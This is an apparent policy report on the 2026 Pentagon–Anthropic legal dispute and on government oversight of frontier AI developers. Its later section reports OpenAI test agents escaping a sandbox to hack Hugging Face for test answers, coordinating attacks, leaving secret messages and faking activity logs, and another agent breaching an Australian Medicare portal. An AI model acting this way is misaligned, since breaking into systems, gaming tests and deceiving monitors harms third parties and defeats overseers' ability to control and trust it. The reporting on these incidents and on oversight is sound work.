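The government threatened one measure against Anthropic and took four others within eight days. Their reach varied widely.

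| Measure (2026) | Whom it affected | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 24 | Anthropic | To supply Claude without the two limits; the government did not carry out the threat |
| President's directive, February 27 | Every federal agency | To stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out |
| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Every company that does business with the military | To end all commercial activity with Anthropic |
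| First supply-chain risk designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252), March 3 | Anthropic and the Pentagon's suppliers | To keep Anthropic's products out of contracts for national-security systems |
| Second supply-chain risk designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713), March 3 | Anthropic and the Pentagon's suppliers | To keep Anthropic's software and services out of the Pentagon's current and future contracts |

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's directive at once, although most had no part in the dispute. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on a shared AI platform the same day. The Treasury and the State Department ended their use of it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

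Hegseth's order to contractors had the broadest scope. Read literally, it barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. It would also have applied to Google, which owned at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock and did business with the Pentagon. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions and concerns. The government's lawyers later admitted that no statute authorized the order.

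The two designations rested on different laws. The first law concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The second is worded more broadly, and Anthropic warned that a designation under it could start a process for excluding the company from the whole government. Anthropic said the government had never publicly used this power. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the risk analysis behind both designations. An early March memorandum gave Pentagon offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth canceled the $200 million agreement.

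On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation, but the appeals court in Washington left the second designation in force. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, from April Anthropic could work with agencies other than the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

The Commerce Department also reportedly placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12 and lifted them on June 30. Harris and Cho list the controls among the government's actions toward the company but do not say that the contract dispute led to them.

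### Essential or a risk?

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened either to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude or to remove it from the Pentagon's supply chain. Forcing the company to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would have meant treating it as essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation treated it as a danger. The district court took this contradiction as evidence that the government did not sincerely fear sabotage.

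The two ideas can be compatible. Depending heavily on a supplier can make a government afraid that the supplier will fail or refuse, as Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows. The Pentagon could reasonably have said that it needed Claude but could not rely on it. It could have bought from Anthropic while paying for a replacement, or excluded Claude only from tasks where a refusal could lead to deaths.

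The contradiction is real if the government feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its models, because compulsion would then have forced engineers whom the Pentagon distrusted to prepare software for its most sensitive systems. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months after he called it a security risk. A transition period is a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it is hard to explain if the supplier might sabotage a war. On March 4, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

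Compelling Anthropic might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. An order might have overridden the two contract terms, but Anthropic's staff would still have had to train a version of Claude that refused fewer requests. It is unsettled whether the Act could require them to do so, and the engineers could have walked out, like the steelworkers in 1952.

### How replaceable was Claude?

According to Anthropic's brief, Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" AI model. But several other companies made models that could do much of the same work, and the Pentagon already had contracts with three of them.

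OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sound much like Anthropic's limits, but Anthropic's limits ruled out some lawful uses, while OpenAI's principles rule out none where they only repeat existing law. The agreement also reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

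Harris and Cho report that by May 1 the Pentagon had also agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in all new AI contracts. A supplier that accepted the clause could still use training or added safeguards to influence what its model refused, but it gave up the right to prohibit a lawful use by contract.

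Replacing Claude still took longer than planned. The 180 days ended around the beginning of September, but it was not until after the appeals ruling late that month that a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But in November, when asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said only that it did not do so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out office work or defensive cybersecurity.

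A replacement time of seven or eight months suggests that the Pentagon was moderately dependent on Anthropic. The Pentagon had working copies it could keep using while it prepared substitutes, an option it lacked with SpaceX, so it could punish Anthropic without immediately losing the tool.

The Pentagon had more trouble doing without Anthropic's newest technology. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it to government partners for defensive work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it by the end of that month. Michael told CNBC in May that the government was treating Mythos as a separate national-security matter. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials cite the Pentagon's continued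 interest in the model as a sign of the harm that excluding the company could do. The officials were backing Anthropic in court, but the government's own dealings with the company support their argument.

Anthropic also had a lot to lose. It told the California court that the measures, if they stood, would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, before they took full effect, so the company's later growth does not show that the forecast was wrong. But Anthropic had enough other customers to survive without the Pentagon. On November 19, with the second designation still in force, it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

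## Anthropic in court: who may set limits on military AI

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws on the same day, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under Section 3252, before a trial judge in California, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

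On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1. Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under differently worded laws, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global electronics industry had left military networks open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The 2018 Act uses broader language, which the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out in full.

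| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
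| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain this to Congress | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest calls for immediate action |
| Outcome in 2026 | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

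The two designations also affect contractors differently. Government lawyers told the California court that the first designation did not prohibit an engineer at a defense firm from using Claude, under an ordinary software license, to write code for a Pentagon system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. The second designation can prohibit this. Once the Pentagon applies the order to a contract, the firm may not use Anthropic's products to perform it, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

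### The California ruling

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking. To win, it had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason the government took those measures. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have taken them anyway.

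The government said that a quarrel over contract terms was not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been arguing in public about how far a government should use AI against its own citizens and in war. She relied largely on what officials had written to determine the government's motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote in its risk analysis that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal.

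The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found this inconsistent with its other filings, where it said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If the government feared this, Anthropic could not have removed the fear by accepting the "all lawful uses" clause, so its refusal could not by itself explain the designation. Her inference is strong but not conclusive, since a customer can lose trust in a supplier during a negotiation and then worry about everything it sells. But the Pentagon had used Claude under the same two limits from the start, and Lin found no sign in the record that it distrusted Anthropic before the dispute became public.

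Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this looser test did not apply, because the government had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it, which no ordinary customer can do. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too. At the hearing she asked whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the Constitution, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

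Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. She cited a Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and ban liquor sales to them. The Court held that officials could not impose such a disgrace, with legal consequences, without first hearing the person. Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation only after it sued. A hearing might have mattered, because Anthropic could have quickly corrected the mistaken assumption in the risk analysis that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

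Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert attacks and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress required. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss the milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because the missing steps might have changed the decision.

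Anthropic lost one important claim. It cited the steel seizure case to argue that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority. Because Anthropic had mentioned the procurement laws only in passing, she did not decide whether the ban defied Congress and so fell into Justice Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. She still prohibited agencies from carrying out the ban, on the ground that it was unlawful retaliation. Her order did not apply to Trump himself, just as the steel companies had sued Commerce Secretary Sawyer rather than Truman.

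Lin wrote in the ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It could have let the agreement lapse, or written the disputed clause into a new contract and bought from a company that accepted it.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military purchasing during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, government lawyers similarly argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware, according to NPR's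 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the Act's definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that the word does not always imply a bad motive and that the Act applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude works. Katsas called this a "certainty" and accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions" (RedState).

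His reading fits the dictionary and explains why Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person", but it makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant. Congress listed a person who "maliciously" introduces an unwanted function. If any deliberate change that disrupts a product's function already counts as manipulation, a supplier that introduces an unwanted function without malice is covered too, and Congress had no reason to mention malice. The broad reading also covers every major AI developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier's main protection is then the requirement that the secretary find its exclusion necessary and milder measures inadequate.

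Katsas found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision in three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

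Lin, by contrast, had found that Anthropic could not enforce its two limits technically. Both statements can be true, because Lin was describing the copies of Claude the Pentagon already had, while Katsas was also considering models Anthropic might train later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Katsas relied on possible updates and on refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. Those refusals concerned other work, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic would use training to enforce the two disputed limits. But the Act requires only a risk, and courts usually defer to a defense secretary's judgment about whether one exists.

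Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had not needed a designation. At the May hearing, its lawyer said that if Hegseth only wanted to keep Claude out of military systems, he could have used his ordinary purchasing powers, according to Law & Crime. The government had told Lin that those powers would be inadequate when Anthropic was a subcontractor, because its software could reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. That is the best reason for a special order, but Lin pointed out that Michael's analysis never mentioned it and that ordinary rules also restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would be enough.

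### The steps the Pentagon skipped

The 2018 Act requires the Pentagon to notify a supplier and hear its reply before excluding it. Hegseth declared the matter urgent and acted without taking those steps first. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit treated this failure as harmless error. It also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had told Anthropic its reasons promptly and then let it respond. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but the Pentagon refused in early June, MLex reported.

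A later hearing gives a supplier less protection than an earlier one, especially when the official reviewing the decision has already said publicly that it "is final", as Hegseth had. But an earlier hearing probably would not have changed the majority's reasoning. Anthropic could have shown that it had no access to deployed models, but it could not have denied that it trains Claude to refuse some requests.

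The D.C. Circuit had been stricter five weeks earlier, on August 18, when it ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a "Chinese military company". In a passage that Lin quoted, the court said it could not presume that hearing from Hesai earlier would have made no difference. It left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure, so a similar ruling might not have lifted Anthropic's designation at once, but it would have required the Pentagon to hear the company's objections before deciding again.

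### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the Act too broadly. She wrote that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

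Her objection matters for the compliance model in the first section. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying from it. Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon can also stop its other contractors from using the supplier's product in their Pentagon work. This added penalty makes suppliers more likely to accept the Pentagon's terms, whether those terms serve a military need or help officials do something they should not.

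The ruling may also lead suppliers to disclose less. Anthropic published its restrictions and explained how it trained Claude, and the majority cited that training as proof of manipulation. A company that trained its model to refuse the same tasks without disclosing it would give the Pentagon less evidence to use against the company, but would leave commanders with a less predictable tool. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring every supplier to disclose the refusals it trains into a model.

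### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. One statute concerns adversaries and the other applies to any person, so a supplier can fall under the second without falling under the first. The government told the D.C. Circuit in September that the designations involved "different statutory authorities, different scopes, and different agency processes", in a filing quoted by MLex (2026).

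The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because both designations rested on the same analysis. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and that the company's support for regulating AI was not a factor.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different government actions. Lin judged the first designation together with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were full of political insults and reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the order under the 2018 Act, which covers just the Pentagon's own supply chain and is much easier to explain as a purchasing decision. Neither court has to follow the other. The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order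 to the appeals court for the western states, which put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the western appeals court eventually agrees with Lin about the motive, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the dispute.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the request as pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, expects the full court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and courts grant very few such requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as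 binding unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

### The argument against a company veto

Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, and one, filed by Joel Thayer, supported the government. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the Trump administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement on the California ruling, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the phrase "national security" cannot end a court's review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

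Thayer also accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, so he disagrees with Anthropic about whether a company may sell to the military while restricting lawful uses of its product. The democratic case against such restrictions is that voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a defense secretary, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose Congress funds an automated missile defense and military lawyers approve it, but the company that makes the only AI model good enough to run it forbids firing without human involvement. The company's executives would then have overruled the elected officials responsible for the decision.

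The example depends on only one model being good enough. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's conditions did not deprive it of military AI. The argument would be much stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limit. A few executives could then in effect prohibit something the law allows, even if each was only declining a sale. Officials would have to persuade one of them, build their own model or ask Congress for the power to compel them.

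Thayer's point about uncertainty is strong where lives depend on a system working, because a commander needs to know in advance which requests a model will refuse. But an "all lawful uses" clause does not remove refusals trained into the model. Testing, and disclosure of what the supplier has trained the model to refuse, would address the problem more directly. The Pentagon would need both even from a company that had accepted all its terms.

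### The argument that declining a sale is not command

Former service secretaries, the civilians who run the Army, Navy and Air Force, joined retired senior officers in a brief for Anthropic. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, filed another with the Institute for Security and Technology. Their support shows that some people with experience running the armed forces do not see the company's limits as a threat to civilian control, though it does not prove Anthropic right.

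One argument for the company is that the defense secretary is not the only civilian in charge. Congress decides what powers he has, and courts decide whether he has stayed within them. Congress gave itself a part in the decision by requiring him to explain to its committees why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters omitted that explanation. No statute authorized his order to contractors. By striking down both the decision and the order, Lin was enforcing the will of one set of elected officials against another, much as the Supreme Court had done in the steel case.

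This argument supports the California ruling well, but it does not show that Anthropic's limits were wise or that the company should decide how soldiers use AI. The argument can also favor the Pentagon, because Congress passed the 2018 Act too. If Katsas read the Act correctly, elected legislators gave the secretary the power to exclude a supplier that insists on such limits. Anyone who relies on Congress's authority over the executive has to accept it in both cases. Henderson replies that Congress never granted this power.

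The other argument is that a seller's refusal is different from an order. Anthropic could not give soldiers orders, and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. This is slightly too simple, since Anthropic was already a supplier and wanted to keep selling on its own terms. A supplier that can withdraw a service in the middle of a battle does have something close to command, as Ukrainian units found when their Starlink connections failed, but Anthropic had no way to cut off its service like that.

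Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may never review their decision. A supplier's limit gives someone outside the government a reason to object before officials use a model against the public. But this safeguard is weak because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the government can turn to a supplier with fewer objections. Voters also did not elect the people who wrote the limit. Such a limit cannot replace a law that applies to every supplier and official.

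### What Congress has decided

Congress has mostly regulated autonomous weapons by asking for information about them. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can change without a vote in Congress. The directive, last rewritten in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

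The annual defense authorization acts, which set military policy, now require the Pentagon to report more to Congress. The act for 2024 requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. The same act makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These provisions give Congress information it can act on, but the Pentagon still decides about other autonomous weapons.

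Surveillance law has a gap that bears on Anthropic's concern. The government generally needs a court's permission to wiretap an American inside the country, but agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying much of this data. The Senate did not take it up.

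When Anthropic and the Pentagon began to argue, no statute specified which limits an AI company could write into a military contract. Hegseth's rule that such contracts must allow any lawful use is only department policy, which a later secretary could withdraw. Congress could instead list the uses that need a human decision or a court's approval, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It could also amend the 2018 Act to specify whether a restriction that a supplier discloses counts as manipulation, the question that divided Katsas and Henderson.

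## Frontier AI developers in 2026: what governments know and what they can order

As a customer, the Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic. But developers do some of their riskiest work before a model is for sale, while they train and test it inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, when the agents broke into the systems of an Australian government agency and another American company. The Australian government learned of the break-in from an email that OpenAI was not legally required to send.

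### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance program, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on the portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released in November.

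OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security staff had recorded it by August 12, during a search of past tests that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the government received no formal notice until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

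The notice reached Services Australia by email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. On September 15 they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident low in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on September 19. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year to examine models like OpenAI's, heard the same day, but only after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

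News that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal reached the top of the government 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to pass the report up. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York a few days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

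On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

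The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Services Australia checked its own logs against the company's account. But the government relied on OpenAI to tell it about the incident.

### No duty to report

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that Australian law required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. The law had no equivalent rule for a developer whose model had broken into someone else's system. On September 18, a briefing for the responsible minister stated that the incident had no regulatory implications.

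Criminal law did not help either. The federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same report says the agent broke no current law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking." A prosecutor would normally have to show that a person intended the unauthorized access, and OpenAI said its models had done things the company did not intend.

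A 72-hour reporting deadline that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have expired on August 15, almost four weeks before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Closing that gap requires a duty to monitor tests as they run. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had begun this monitoring, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

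On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can penalize companies for breaking mandatory security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checking, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This would avoid the problem of intent, because guilt would depend on what the company did beforehand.

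The plans are less firm than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that, under the recommendations on reporting and on criminal law, the government need only "consider" changes. The bill is not due in Parliament until 2027. The government has not published the review itself, so outsiders cannot tell what it found about OpenAI's conduct.

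Australia cannot easily enforce its rules by inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling AI services to Australians. OpenAI and Anthropic also had partnerships with planned data centers that needed Australian government clearance. Using this leverage could draw opposition from the Trump administration, which had already attacked Australian rules for social media companies as censorship.

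### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents running those models escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

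Hugging Face's own staff stopped the intrusion on their servers and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted its researchers' access to it. Both companies acted on their own authority and did not have to wait for an official.

OpenAI also chose the outside investigators. It invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three of their researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

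However, Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI also limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents but contains little about the managers, whose conduct a regulator would need to understand before deciding on a penalty.

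### Why California's law did not apply

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On August 10, 2026, an official from that office told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why he was arguably right. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. New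 York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but not that the risk of catastrophe increased. California's officials had stated their position more than two weeks before METR's report, and OpenAI could have refused the inquiry that produced the new evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should produce this kind of information, whereas these laws make the duty to report depend on already having it.

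California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the break-in. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, but Mission Local found that they had obtained little.

The state might have learned little even from a report that met the threshold, since Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary. They would instead have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also let an agency update the list of reportable events as the technology changes and investigate serious cases.

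### Restraints the companies chose

OpenAI put several restraints on itself after July. In August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In late September, after more incidents, it again stopped training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the company slowed down while facing a possible stock market listing and growing competition. The pauses probably hurt its business, which is a reason to take them seriously.

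OpenAI also limited what it released. It judged that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber danger, the highest in its own safety rules. It released Astra in September but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

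On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer and watch how it builds and tests its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see problems as they arise, whereas METR and Redwood came in after the attack and stayed for six days. American bank regulators similarly place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. But banks have to admit their examiners, while an AI company that invites evaluators can decide what they see, whom they may tell and when they leave.

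In each of these cases the company wrote the rule, judged whether its model had broken it, and decided how long the restriction would last. The executives who stopped a training run could restart it the next day. Even state legislators who had worked on AI safety laws resorted to asking companies for promises. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on September 4 lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

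California's law makes some of these promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a court can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported. The law leaves the content of a framework almost entirely to the company and "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company can therefore relax its rules, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

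### What each government may do

A government might want the power to obtain information from a developer, inspect its models, stop it from training or releasing them, and fine it. Many laws provide only some of these powers.

| | Information | Inspection | Halting | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | No legal duty | Outside auditor, by agreement | None | None |
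| California | Public safety frameworks; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | No routine inspections | No direct power | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Public safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No routine inspections | No direct power | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents | Commission or its experts can test a model | Can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
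| China | Filing and security assessment before many public launches | Regulators can demand details of training data and algorithms | Can suspend a service | Under data and cybersecurity laws |
| Australia, planned | Rapid incident reports | By the AI Safety Institute | None announced | "Significant", amount not set |

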